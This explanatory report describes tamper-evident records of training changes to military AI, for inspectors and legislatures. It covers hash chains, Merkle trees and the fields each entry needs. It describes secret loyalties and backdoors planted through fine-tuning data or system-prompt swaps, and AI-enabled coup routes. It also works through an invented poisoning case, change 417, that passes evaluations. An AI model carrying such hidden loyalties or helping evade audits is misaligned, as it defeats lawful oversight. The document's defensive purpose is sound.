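# Tamper-evident records of training changes to military AI, for inspectors general and legislatures

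## Why a military would record every training change

A change record is an armed force's log of every change anyone makes to its AI models in service, including who approved the change and how the changed model performed in testing. People keep changing these models by feeding them new data, adjusting settings, rewriting standing instructions or replacing one version with another. Each of these is a training change, meaning an act that alters how a deployed model behaves. The record is for readers outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee. Months or years later, they may want to know who changed a model and how, and the people they would have to ask may have good reason to lie.

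### How a model gets its behaviour

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a program combines incoming data, such as an image, a radio message or a written order, with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are set by a training program rather than written by hand. The program runs the model on examples, called training data, measures how far each answer is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A programmer may well find no line of code that makes a drone accept orders from a brigade commander, because that behavior comes from the examples and is spread across the weights. This is why *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with American, Australian, New Zealand and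 British partners, warns that an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the logic of the system.

Engineers usually adapt a large model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Training a new model from scratch is slow and costs much more. During training, engineers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Before a new checkpoint enters service, testers run evaluations, which are fixed sets of scored test cases. An operator can also change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, by rewriting the system prompt (the text that precedes every input) or loosening a filter (a separate program that blocks certain inputs or answers). These count as training changes too, because anyone who wanted to redirect a model could use them.

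Evaluations cover only the cases somebody thought to include, so a model with a disposition that appears only under one rare condition can pass them all. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports experiments on small language models in which tests of the finished model mostly missed a planted loyalty to one politician, while a check of the training data picked out planted examples.

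### Retraining as a way of giving orders

A general who wants a battalion to surround a parliament has to tell several hundred people. The order passes through officers who can ask for it in writing, delay it, refuse it or call a journalist. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming missiles to be a false alarm and did not pass it up the chain of command, although procedure required him to. The paper asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could permit such disobedience.

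If machines do the battalion's work, someone can give them an order through training. An engineer fine-tunes the command model on examples that treat orders from a certain office as valid, then loads the new weights onto every machine. No person receives the order. The change stays in every copy of the model until someone replaces the weights, whereas an ordinary order covers one occasion and lapses. It may also have no effect until a condition known only to its makers is met. The text of an illegal written order incriminates its author, but a file of weights doesn't, because nobody can read it the way they read a sentence. The closest thing to the text of the order is the training data, along with the request and approvals for the change, and these records survive only if somebody keeps them.

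The comparison applies only to the extent that military work is automated. A model that labels objects in photographs does not carry out orders, so whoever retrains it can at most hide information from the people who rely on it or mislead them.

### The threat: a coup without soldiers

In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper argues that the political danger arises because even dictators depend on other people. Mature democracies rarely see a coup attempt because soldiers stay loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If machines could fully replace those soldiers, a plotter would not need to win them over. The plotter would not need a fully automated force either, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could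 keep other units from intervening.

The report describes three conditions that would raise the risk. The first is singular loyalty, in which the machines openly obey one leader, perhaps because a head of state insisted on it as commander-in-chief and nobody settled what they should do when his orders break the law. The second is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition trained into a model to advance the interests of a particular person or group while the model appears to serve the institution that runs it. The third is exclusive access by a few people to the most capable AI, which would help them plan, hack, or hide a loyalty so well that auditors with weaker tools would miss it.

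Out of these conditions come four military routes to a coup, and a change record bears on them very unequally.

- **Flawed command structure.** The machines obey a single person by design. The record would show who approved the design, but if the arrangement was official there may be little left to discover.
- **Secret loyalties.** Here the record matters most, because somebody had to put the loyalty into the model, and training is the obvious way to do it.
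- **Hacking.** An intruder who alters the weights leaves a model that no longer matches the record. An intruder who steals the means of sending valid orders leaves the model as it was, and a comparison would turn up nothing.
- **A secret build-up.** A faction (a group inside the government, the forces or a contractor that wants the machines to serve it instead of the lawful chain of command) might manufacture an army of its own. It would hardly keep a log for inspectors.

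Even on the route where the record helps most, it may start too late. Forethought argues that the crucial moment may come long before a military buys anything. The head of an AI company could have the company's AI systems make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors, including the ones that end up in weapons. A log that began on the day of delivery would miss this tampering, even if it recorded every later change accurately.

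The report's safeguards are rules, technical measures to enforce them, and a distribution of power among people who can check one another. It recommends that no one person command enough military machines to stage a coup, either because large groups of them answer to many junior officers or because several people must approve their orders. Several independent AI projects should supply the models, and the machines should have a hard-coded off-switch that does not depend on the model's judgement. During model development, different teams should control different stages, more than one person should review all code, and access controls should restrict even senior executives. Auditors should see the inside of the model, its training data, the training code with its detailed edit history, and other relevant logs. The report also suggests taking a fingerprint of the weights straight after training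 and saving it in several safe places.

They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures, but reply that removing some would require other parties' consent, and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only if they get a clear chance. In any case, most of the auditing measures they ask for depend on the data, code and logs still existing, unaltered, when the auditor arrives, which the change record is meant to ensure.

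### What makes a log tamper-evident

In computer security, a hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A standard formula turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, and changing even one character of the file changes the string. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash under the formulas now in common use, so a hash of a few dozen characters can identify a data set or a checkpoint of many gigabytes.

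A digital signature ties an entry to a private key, which only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key was used to sign the entry and that nobody has edited the entry since. The check cannot show who used the private key, so someone who stole it could also produce valid signatures.

The keepers of an append-only log may add entries but never edit or delete them, so they correct errors by adding new entries. NSA and its partners recommend a similar log for training data, an "immutable, append-only ledger of data changes" with cryptographic signatures, and recommend that whoever makes a revision sign it.

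Calling a log "immutable" overstates its security, because whoever controls the computers that store it can, with enough effort, overwrite it. A tamper-proof log would make that impossible, but no one should count on having one. A tamper-evident log only requires that any later alteration leave a trace that a checker can detect, much as the foil under the lid of a medicine bottle doesn't stop anyone from opening it but shows the buyer that someone has. Such a log is useful only if someone checks it, so its readers matter as much as its construction.

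Overseers are the bodies outside the chain of command that may examine the record. An inspector general investigates waste, fraud and abuse inside a government department and does not take direction from the officials under investigation. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense. A legislative committee responsible for the armed forces can hold hearings, ask for documents and refuse funding through the budget. Audit offices, which examine the executive on the legislature's behalf, are also overseers.

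### Change 417: two approvals and a record

Dual control, a more familiar safeguard, is a rule that no training change takes effect until two authorised people have approved it. An invented case shows what a tamper-evident record would add to it.

An army flies several hundred drones under one command model, which reads incoming orders, checks that the sender is entitled to give them, and assigns tasks to the aircraft. A contractor maintains the model. Change 417 is a fine-tuning run by that contractor with the stated purpose of helping the model handle garbled radio messages. Two officers approve it. The data set holds 40,000 example messages, but about 1,200 of them are unrelated to radio noise and train the model to accept orders from one staff office even when the confirmation that should come down the chain of command is missing. The new checkpoint scores as well as the old one on the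 standard evaluations because no test contains an unconfirmed order from that office. Once the new weights are installed, the drones will follow unconfirmed orders from that office that the old model would have refused.

Suppose first that a single engineer at the contractor is responsible and both officers are honest. Dual control then has a fair chance of stopping the change. An officer who reads 50 messages picked at random has roughly a 78 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 1,200, although she still has to notice what is odd about it. If she asks about it, the change never takes effect and there is nothing to investigate. If both officers sign without reading the messages or noticing anything wrong, the change goes through. The change record would not have stopped it either, but it keeps the data so that someone with more time or a better tool can look again. The engineer might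 also load the weights without following the procedure, leaving no approval or log entry. An overseer would then have to notice that the model in the aircraft matches nothing in the log.

Dual control requires two officers to approve a training change, so if one is part of a plot, the other can still refuse. It gives no protection when both are plotters, because they can meet every formal requirement and leave the same paperwork as for an honest change. If one officer in twenty would join a plot and the pair were picked at random, both would be plotters about once in 400 times. But a faction with any influence over postings will use it to try to get its own people into both positions.

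This case justifies keeping a record. The record preserves the two officers' names, the time, the data, the code and the test results in a form that the two cannot secretly change by themselves. A reader they did not choose can then question the training change, even if neither officer who signed it was suspicious.

A record of training changes helps only once someone reads it, and the detection delay (the time between a training change and its discovery by someone able to act on it) may be longer than a coup takes. An inspector general who finds a malicious change in a quarterly review can still have the weights replaced if the faction behind it has not yet acted. If the faction has already acted, the record can serve as evidence at a trial, provided the courts still function. Whether the risk of discovery would deter a faction is a separate question. Dual control can block a bad change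 before it takes effect, and an army that replaced it with a record would lose its only chance to do so.

### How far today's forces are from this

No military is close to the fully automated force of the coup scenarios. Forethought said in April 2025 that the danger depends on AI far more capable than the systems of that time, and that military AI then followed instructions under human operators who were responsible for its legality. AI has advanced quickly since, and US policy is moving toward wider military use of it. *Artificial Intelligence*, which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, published on 14 October 2026, counts 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February, including automatic target recognition. It also describes a January 2026 strategy that calls for an "AI first" force. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*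 (Trevithick, 2026) reports plans to open a command for autonomous and robotic systems in late 2027. Congress has not yet approved the command, and its funding is also uncertain, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*.

People remain in the loop, but their control may be weakening. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September hearing in Washington doubted that human checks could keep pace. There is also no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A record-keeping duty limited to "autonomous weapons" would therefore start with a dispute over which systems it covers. It would be simpler to apply the duty to every deployed model that can affect the use of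 force.

Oversight inside the Pentagon is thin. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's own plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that auditors also questioned officials on ten AI projects, and that officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but a team that does not know whether anyone will monitor its model in service is unlikely to have settled who will log the changes to it.

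An outsider also cannot infer a military model's rules from what its maker publishes. The constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models directs them to refuse help with illegitimate concentrations of power, but *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) notes that it covers the general-access models, not those supplied to the Pentagon. GAO reports that the January strategy calls for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. Removing such a restriction from a model's training or filters is itself a training change.

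There is little public evidence that any armed force keeps a full record of changes to its models. NSA and its partners advise defence contractors, owners of national security systems and others to keep a ledger, but it would cover only data. The US Air Force has put part of this into practice. According to GovCIO Media's *Air Force, Coast Guard Talk Data Security Efforts for AI Development*, a technology chief on its personnel side described a "golden record" of training data, held in a central store under separate protection so that nobody can poison or change it. Such a reference copy could help an investigator see that someone had altered the data, but she could not use it to find out who approved a fine-tuning run, what code they used, or how the model scored afterwards. If nobody recorded these details at the time, she has no sure way to recover them.

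## What each entry must contain

An investigator who opens the record two years after a training change needs four groups of fields: the data the model was trained on, the code and settings that produced the new weights, the approvals for the change, and the changed model's evaluation results. For most fields, the entry holds only a hash and a line of description. The hashed file, such as a data set or a checkpoint, is stored separately.

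*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes logging many of these fields as a defence against secret modification of AI systems. The paper is about the most advanced general-purpose models rather than weapons, although one example is a drone with a hidden flaw that makes it spare targets carrying a certain marking. Banerjee and Aarne expect most attacks to come through training data. Outsiders can plant text on public websites and hope a developer collects it. Tampering with fine-tuning data usually requires an insider, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check this data less carefully. Most retraining of a military model already in service would probably be fine-tuning, so the entry must guard against insiders, possibly including the person who fills it in.

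### Data

For every data set, the entry gives the source, the collector, the date, a hash of the complete set, and each filter or transformation in the order engineers applied it. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) offers a list of fields that attaches a person and a date to most steps, including cleaning, labelling and the decision to leave examples out. An inspector can then interview a named engineer about work done on a specific day, which she could not do if the entry listed only "the data team".

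Storage must keep the whole data set, and the hash must cover all of it, because a summary can easily miss the harmful part. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by researchers at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger) in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In a large data set, 250 documents would not shift any average that an approving officer is likely to see.

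Data transformations are the easiest part to lose. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes engineers who prepare data through many improvised steps and later cannot reconstruct them. It proposes software that automatically collects the commands and their output. A change record could include this log and add a hash of the data before and after each step. An inspector could then run the recorded commands on the earlier file and check whether they produce the later one. The entry also needs the version of each data filter, since an insider could let bad examples through by replacing a good filter with a poor one, without touching the data.

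For synthetic training examples, which are written by another model, the entry identifies that model by its hash and keeps the prompts and settings that produced the text. Banerjee and Aarne consider this information critical because of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output looks harmless and is unrelated to the trait. This requires both models to descend from the same base model. An army would meet that condition if it used its current command model to write practice messages for the next version. An inspector would then learn little from reading the messages, and the identity of the generating model might be her only lead.

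### Code and settings

Each entry records the training code's commit, the identifier that version-control software gives to each saved state of the code. It also records the hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose before training, such as how large each adjustment to the weights may be. The entry must include the random seed, a number the program uses to generate its random choices, including the order of the examples. It also lists the versions of software libraries and the type of hardware, because both can affect the result.

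Each entry must contain a hash of the starting weights and a hash of the final weights, which link it to the rest of the record. The starting hash should match the final hash of an earlier entry. If it matches none, either somebody changed the model without recording the change or the entry is wrong.

For a very simple model, these fields are enough to rebuild the result by hand. Vonderhaar and colleagues saved the data, the cleaning steps and the resulting formula for a linear regression, which fits a straight line to points, and then recovered the same formula in a spreadsheet. With a model that has billions of weights, even the original program may give slightly different numbers on a second run, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. Recording the random seed, libraries and hardware reduces the difference. Replay, which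 means re-running part of a recorded training run to check whether it gives the recorded result, depends on having these details.

### How much to keep

At each training step, the program adjusts the weights once, using a batch of examples. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a full history might store, for every step, some or all of the weights before and after, the computed adjustments, the optimiser state (running averages that the training program uses to size the next adjustment), the settings, the error, the random seeds and the batch of data. They add that this would probably create "major storage bottlenecks" and that nobody yet has a solution that scales.

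A common training set-up needs about 14 bytes for each of a model's parameters, or individual weights: 2 for the working copy of the weight, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that comes to about 980 gigabytes.

- One snapshot: 70 billion × 14 bytes = 980 billion bytes, or about 0.98 terabytes.
- A snapshot at each of 10,000 steps: about 9,800 terabytes, or 9.8 petabytes.
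- A 32-byte hash at each of 10,000 steps: 320,000 bytes, or 320 kilobytes.

The hashes would fit in an email attachment. One processor core hashing 2 gigabytes a second would need about eight minutes for a single snapshot, but large training runs spread the weights over many machines, and each machine can hash its own share. A Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one, lets the entry carry a single value for the whole run.

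The usual compromise is to hash every step and keep a full checkpoint at intervals. With one checkpoint every 500 steps, the example run produces 20 checkpoints totaling 19.6 terabytes, which fit on a single large hard drive. An investigator who doubts one stretch of the run can start from the checkpoint before it, repeat at most 500 steps, and compare the result with the record. The investigator can also compare the checkpoints with a log of the model's errors. Banerjee and Aarne point out that crude tampering, such as adding random noise to the weights, makes the error jump noticeably from the logged curve.

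A hash can confirm that a file is the original, but nobody can rebuild the file from it. If someone deletes the training data and leaves its hash, the inspector knows that two officers approved a data set with that hash but can never learn what was in it. Without the final weights, she cannot test the model unless she finds a copy in a machine and matches it to the hash. Without the intermediate checkpoints, she has to repeat the run from the beginning, at full cost and with more opportunity for numerical differences to build up. A hash whose file is missing still shows that the file existed, which gives her a reason to ask who removed it.

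The most informative files are often the smallest. The 40,000 messages behind change 417, at perhaps 2 kilobytes each, take up about 80 megabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of one snapshot. An army short of storage should delete some snapshots and keep all the data, code, prompts and test answers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping training data on write-once drives, which accept new files but refuse to overwrite old ones, with copies in separate places and periodic re-hashing to detect damage. Because nobody can reclaim space on such a drive, it suits small files that an inspector may want in ten years better than petabytes of snapshots.

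### Approvals

An inspector could learn little from signatures and times alone, so the approval fields should also give each signer's role at the time and the name of whoever assigned that person to the approval duty, in case a faction arranged the posting. Other fields name the person who requested the change, the one who ran the training and the one who loaded the result.

The entry also has to preserve what the approvers saw. Suppose both officers received a two-page summary that left out the planted messages. If the entry contains only their signatures, an inspector cannot tell whether the engineer deceived them or they were complicit. A hash of the exact package they received, with a log of which files they opened, helps her tell which happened. Honest officers should want this record too, because it could help clear them.

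Banerjee and Aarne ask for deployment logs that record who approved the release, what testing took place and what behaviour the developers intended. The statement of intent needs only one sentence. If an engineer declares in advance that a change will not affect which orders the model accepts, and it does, the engineer will find it hard to claim later that the effect was planned.

### Evaluations

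Testers revise their tests, so a score means little unless the entry includes a hash of the exact version used. The full results should also be stored, including the model's answer to every test case, because an average can hide a decline. If a model gains two points on noisy radio messages but loses one on checking the sender, its average score still rises.

Failed and abandoned runs need entries because an engineer who can leave them out can keep trying until a bad model passes. If each flawed version had a one-in-ten chance of passing by luck, an engineer who trained 20 would have about an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. An inspector who saw only the record of the successful run would not know about the other 19.

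Overseers cannot count on engineers to record all this voluntarily. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 public software projects that used tools for privacy, fairness, safety or explanation. Developers commonly logged performance, but not the measures that a fairness or privacy auditor would want. These were civilian projects, and military inspectors would look for different measures, such as how often a model refuses an unconfirmed order. But the reason for the gap probably applies to military projects too. Engineers log what helps them build the model, and as Padovani and colleagues note, the benefit of recording more is often not obvious to those who have to do it.

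### Prompts, filters and monitoring

Banerjee and Aarne mention a system prompt swap, in which an attacker replaces the model's standing instructions with a version that contains the trigger for a backdoor. A fine-tuning run in spring might teach the model to respond to an odd phrase, and a harmless-looking edit in autumn might then add that phrase to the prompt. An inspector can connect the two changes only if the record holds the full text of the prompt before and after the edit.

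Entries for filters give the version, the list of blocked content and the threshold at which the filter activates. Monitoring settings determine which outputs raise an alarm, who receives it and how long the system keeps the outputs. The record should include these settings too, because making an alarm less sensitive can hide a change in the model's behavior, even though it does not itself change that behavior. The files are small and software can log each edit automatically, which matters if operators rewrite prompts for every mission.

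### Changes that someone refused

Rejected changes need entries too, even though they never reach a deployed model, because they show what somebody wanted the model to do. The entry for a rejected change holds the request, the data, the names and the reason for refusal. An engineer whom one pair of officers turned down may reword the request and take it to another pair, and a record that contained only approvals would show only the successful request. The entry also protects the officer who refused. If her superiors move her to another post a week later, an inspector can see that the move followed the refusal.

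### What current rules require

American rules cover parts of this entry. Federal agencies draw their security requirements from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue published by NIST, the US standards institute. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* reproduces the catalogue's audit controls and marks which ones apply under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. Each audit record must show what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who was involved. The catalogue also lists write-once storage for audit records and a two-person rule for deleting them, but no FedRAMP baseline includes either. The organisation chooses which events to log and how long to keep the records. It must explain why the events it chose would support later investigations, but an agency that never considered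 fine-tuning an event could still comply.

The catalogue's change-control family, listed in the index *NIST 800-53 v5 Controls*, comes closer. It includes controls on testing and documenting changes, analysing their impact, restricting who may make them and retaining earlier configurations. New weights could count as a configuration change, but these general rules for computer systems do not specifically require records of training data, seeds or abandoned runs. NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated in October 2026, offers a concept paper and an annotated outline on predictive models, but controls for AI developers are still a proposal.

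The May 2025 guidance from NSA, the US cyber defence agency CISA and their partners is more specific, but it is only advice, and its signed ledger covers just training data. The 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and calls for renewed testing after a system changes. It does not require an append-only log of training changes, and a command model that only checks orders and assigns tasks might fall outside its definition of an autonomous weapon.

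Congress came closest to the subject in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to bind contractors to it through procurement rules. The framework must address insider threats, data poisoning and tampering. The material it protects includes source code, weights, training data and the software that evaluates a model, which is most of what an entry would refer to. But the section does not require contractors to log each change, keep the approvals or preserve test results for an overseer, and it requires the Pentagon to weigh any security gain against slower AI development.

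The Pentagon owed Congress a status report in mid-June 2026, 180 days after enactment. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won’t stop bullets* later noted that the deadline had passed, and it is unclear whether the report has arrived. The law tells the Pentagon to build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks contractors' security. The Pentagon halted the next phase of that scheme, according to Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps*. In September, officials were still working through industry comments on how to reform the scheme, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*.

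A record-keeping duty might fit better under U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), which orders a department-wide policy with standards for auditing and monitoring AI systems. The standards are meant to protect against corruption and "unauthorized manipulation", but an audit that checked only whether changes were authorised would pass any change that two conspiring officers had signed. Bills such as the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), on secure and accountable military use of AI, could add duties.

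### The entry for change 417

Here is how the invented case would look in such a record, with shortened hashes. The right-hand column shows whether software captured each item or a person typed it.

| Field | Content | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve reading of garbled radio messages | Engineer |
| Intended behaviour | No effect on which orders the model accepts | Engineer |
| Data | 40,000 messages, hash 9c41…; 31,000 from exercise recordings, 9,000 synthetic | Software (hash); engineer (sources) |
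| Synthetic data | Written by the command model of change 409; prompts and seed stored | Software |
| Transformations | Remove duplicates, add radio noise, shuffle; hashes before and after each | Software |
| Code and settings | Commit 5be07d2; 64 messages per step, two passes, 1,250 steps; seed 118; libraries and hardware listed | Software |
| Weights | Start e07a… (final weights of change 409); end 41d8… | Software |
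| Files kept | Data, code, start and end weights, all test answers, 1,250 step hashes, a checkpoint every 250 steps | Software |
| Approvals | Officer A, release authority, 17 March, 16:02; Officer B, operations staff, 17 March, 16:09; assigning official named for each | Signatures; personnel office |
| Shown to approvers | Two-page summary with average scores; A opened no messages, B opened 12 | Software |
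| Evaluation | Standard tests, version 31: old model 96.1%, new model 96.2% | Software |
| Other runs | Run 1, 9 March, abandoned: accepted 38 of 200 unconfirmed orders. Reason given: "unstable training" | Software (result); engineer (reason) |
| Prompt, filters, monitoring | Unchanged; current versions identified by hash | Software |
| Loading | 19 March, 05:30, contractor's account; weights match 41d8… | Software |

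The two lines at the top are false, and nothing in the entry shows this directly. If Officer B picked her 12 messages at random, she had about a 31 per cent chance of seeing one of the 1,200 planted ones. The row on other runs is a more promising lead, because training on radio noise should not make a model accept unconfirmed orders, and "unstable training" is a poor explanation for it. An inspector who compares the data from run 1 with the final set can see which messages the engineer removed to get past the test, and this may help her spot the ones he left in. She has this lead only because the logging software captured the abandoned run. The row would be empty if the engineer had first tried it on a computer outside the logging system.

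## Making later alterations detectable

The row about run 1 is the most damaging line in the entry for change 417. Suppose one of the people who run the log's computers is the engineer's friend and deletes that row a week before an inspection. If the entry stood alone, the inspector would have nothing to compare it with. A hash stored beside it wouldn't help, because the friend could replace it with a hash of the shortened entry. She can detect the deletion only if each hash also depends on other entries and someone the friend can't influence holds one of the hashes.

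### A chain of hashes

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) takes the laboratory notebook as its model. A scientist fills the notebook's numbered, sewn-in pages in order and leaves none blank, so it is hard to slip in a page later. Digital files have no binding, so Haber and Stornetta linked the certificates by having the service that dates documents put information from each certificate into the next.

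A change record can use a simple version of this, called a hash chain. Write H for the hash formula and ‖ for joining two pieces of text end to end. Then:

- C₁ = H(entry 1)
- C₂ = H(C₁ ‖ entry 2)
- C₃ = H(C₂ ‖ entry 3)

Each hash value depends on every entry up to that point. If the friend deletes a row from one entry, its value changes, and so does every value after it. He can still hide the deletion by recalculating them all, which takes a computer almost no time. But if an outsider holds one of the later values, the friend would need to find a different text that produces the same hash. Haber and Stornetta saw only one way to cheat, which was to prepare a false chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious checker. That fails once the checker reaches a value she already knows from another source.

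A newspaper can provide the outside record by printing the current hash. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety has done this since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with the current hash in the New York Times. To alter an older entry unnoticed, a forger would also have to replace library copies of the issue that printed the corresponding hash.

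The chain also fixes the order of the entries. In June, nobody can insert an approval backdated to 17 March, because the March values that would follow it already exist and were computed without it. Haber and Stornetta caution that this order is evidence of when someone logged a document, which may be long after it was created. An engineer could have kept a data set for months before logging it.

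The drawback is that a checker must work through every value between the entry she doubts and the value she trusts. Crosby and Wallach (2009) report in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that, for a log of 80 million events, this means 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. If an army logged 10,000 changes a year, an inspector could download all the hashes, and a chain would be good enough. A chain becomes clumsy if software logs every edit to a prompt or filter, or if several overseers want to check the log every day.

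### A tree of eight entries

A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one value, the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give exact rules for public logs of website certificates, the files that let a browser confirm a site's identity. They note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. Their two main rules are:

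- hash of an entry = H(0 ‖ entry)
- hash of a pair = H(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The leading 0 or 1 prevents a forger from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Real hashes are hard to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy formula for pairs: multiply the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits. Suppose the log holds only changes 413 to 420, which makes change 417 entry 5. The bottom row gives an invented hash for each entry.

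```
                         47
                    /          \
               41                  32
             /    \              /    \
          11        44        45        71
         /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
        21  64    58  10    27  52    83  46
entry   1   2     3   4     5   6     7   8
```

For entries 1 and 2, the sum is 3 × 21 + 7 × 64 = 511, which gives 11. The other pairs work the same way, up to the root, 47.

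An inspector now wants to confirm that the entry she has received for change 417 is in the log with root 47. She hashes the entry herself and gets 27. The operator sends her three more hashes, 52, 71 and 41, which together form an inclusion proof. She combines them in the order that the entry's position dictates:

1. 27 and 52: 3 × 27 + 7 × 52 = 445, which gives 45.
2. 45 and 71: 3 × 45 + 7 × 71 = 632, which gives 32.
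3. 41 and 32: 3 × 41 + 7 × 32 = 347, which gives 47.

The result matches the root, so the entry is in the log at position 5, and she has confirmed this without reading the other seven entries. The toy formula has only 100 possible results, so a forger could find a false entry with hash 27 after about a hundred tries. SHA-256, a formula commonly used in practice, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results.

Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. The proof for a log of eight entries needs three hashes because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the proof for a million entries needs about 20 because 20 doublings give 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. In the log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's tree produced a complete proof of about 3 kilobytes. Their prototype added 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, far above any plausible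 rate of retraining.

### Checking that today's log extends yesterday's

The operator issues a log head at regular intervals. This is a short signed statement of the log's name, the number of entries, the root and usually the time. Suppose the head for 31 March gives "8 entries, root 47". The day before, the log held only the first six entries, and its root combined 41 (entries 1 to 4) with 45 (entries 5 and 6). Since 3 × 41 + 7 × 45 = 438, the head for 30 March gives "6 entries, root 38".

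An auditor who holds both heads wants to know whether the operator only added entries or also changed old ones. The operator sends her a consistency proof, which here consists of the hashes 41, 45 and 71. She makes two calculations:

- For yesterday's root, she combines 41 and 45 and gets 38.
- For today's root, she combines 45 and 71 to get 32, then combines 41 and 32 to get 47.

Both results match the signed heads. She used the same 41 and 45 in both calculations, so the first six entries must be identical in the two logs, even though she has read none of them. According to Laurie and colleagues, the number of hashes in such a proof is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up, plus one. For a million entries, the limit is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

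### Editing change 417 after the fact

The audit office keeps a copy of the head for 31 March. In May, the friend deletes the row about run 1 from the entry for change 417. The entry's hash changes from 27 to 34. Further up the tree, 45 becomes 66, 32 becomes 95, and the root becomes 88. An inspector who checks the shortened entry calculates a root of 88, but the audit office's copy has 47, so she knows that someone has altered the log since 31 March. If she finds an old backup of the entry, she can recognise it as genuine because it gives the root 47.

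The friend needs the operator's signing key to issue a valid head with root 88. If he has it, he can sign "8 entries, root 88", and the signature will pass every test. If no outsider kept the earlier head, no calculation will reveal the fraud. If the audit office did keep it, there are now two valid signatures on different roots for the same eight entries. An honest operator never signs such a pair, so either the operator cheated or somebody else used its key.

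A thief who has the key can still add false entries to the end of the log from then on, and his new head will be consistent with the old ones. But the operator's next head will conflict with the thief's, and anyone who holds both will notice. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft standard for logs whose entries stay private, therefore recommends that outside parties keep every head they receive, not only the latest.

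The people who submit entries can hold evidence too. In Certificate Transparency, the log returns a signed receipt for each accepted submission, and the holder can later demand an inclusion proof. An operator who cannot produce one has not run the log correctly. Officer B could keep such a receipt for her approval of change 417. Crosby and Wallach also require submitters to pass each new log head to auditors immediately, so that submitters cannot later conspire with the operator to change what they submitted. That precaution suits the contractor, who may have more reason than anyone to want the entry changed.

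Until a head reaches an outsider, an insider can rewrite new entries freely. Officer B signed at 16:09, so if the operator sends out heads only at midnight, the friend has nearly eight hours to remove the row. If the operator sends one every hour on the hour, he has 51 minutes, plus the time the recipient takes to accept the head.

The method proves that nobody has changed an entry since the operator committed to it in a log head, but not that the entry was true or that every training change has an entry. For example, the statement that change 417 would have "no effect on which orders the model accepts" was false when the engineer typed it, and the log preserves it just as it does the true entries.

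A hash also protects only the text it covers. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, describe a hash-chained ledger of training steps and acknowledge that it does not prove the training was done correctly. The ledger's fingerprint of the data set covers the documents' identifiers, so someone could replace a document without changing the fingerprint, unless each identifier is itself a hash of the document. The data hash in the entry for change 417 avoids this weakness because it covers the messages themselves.

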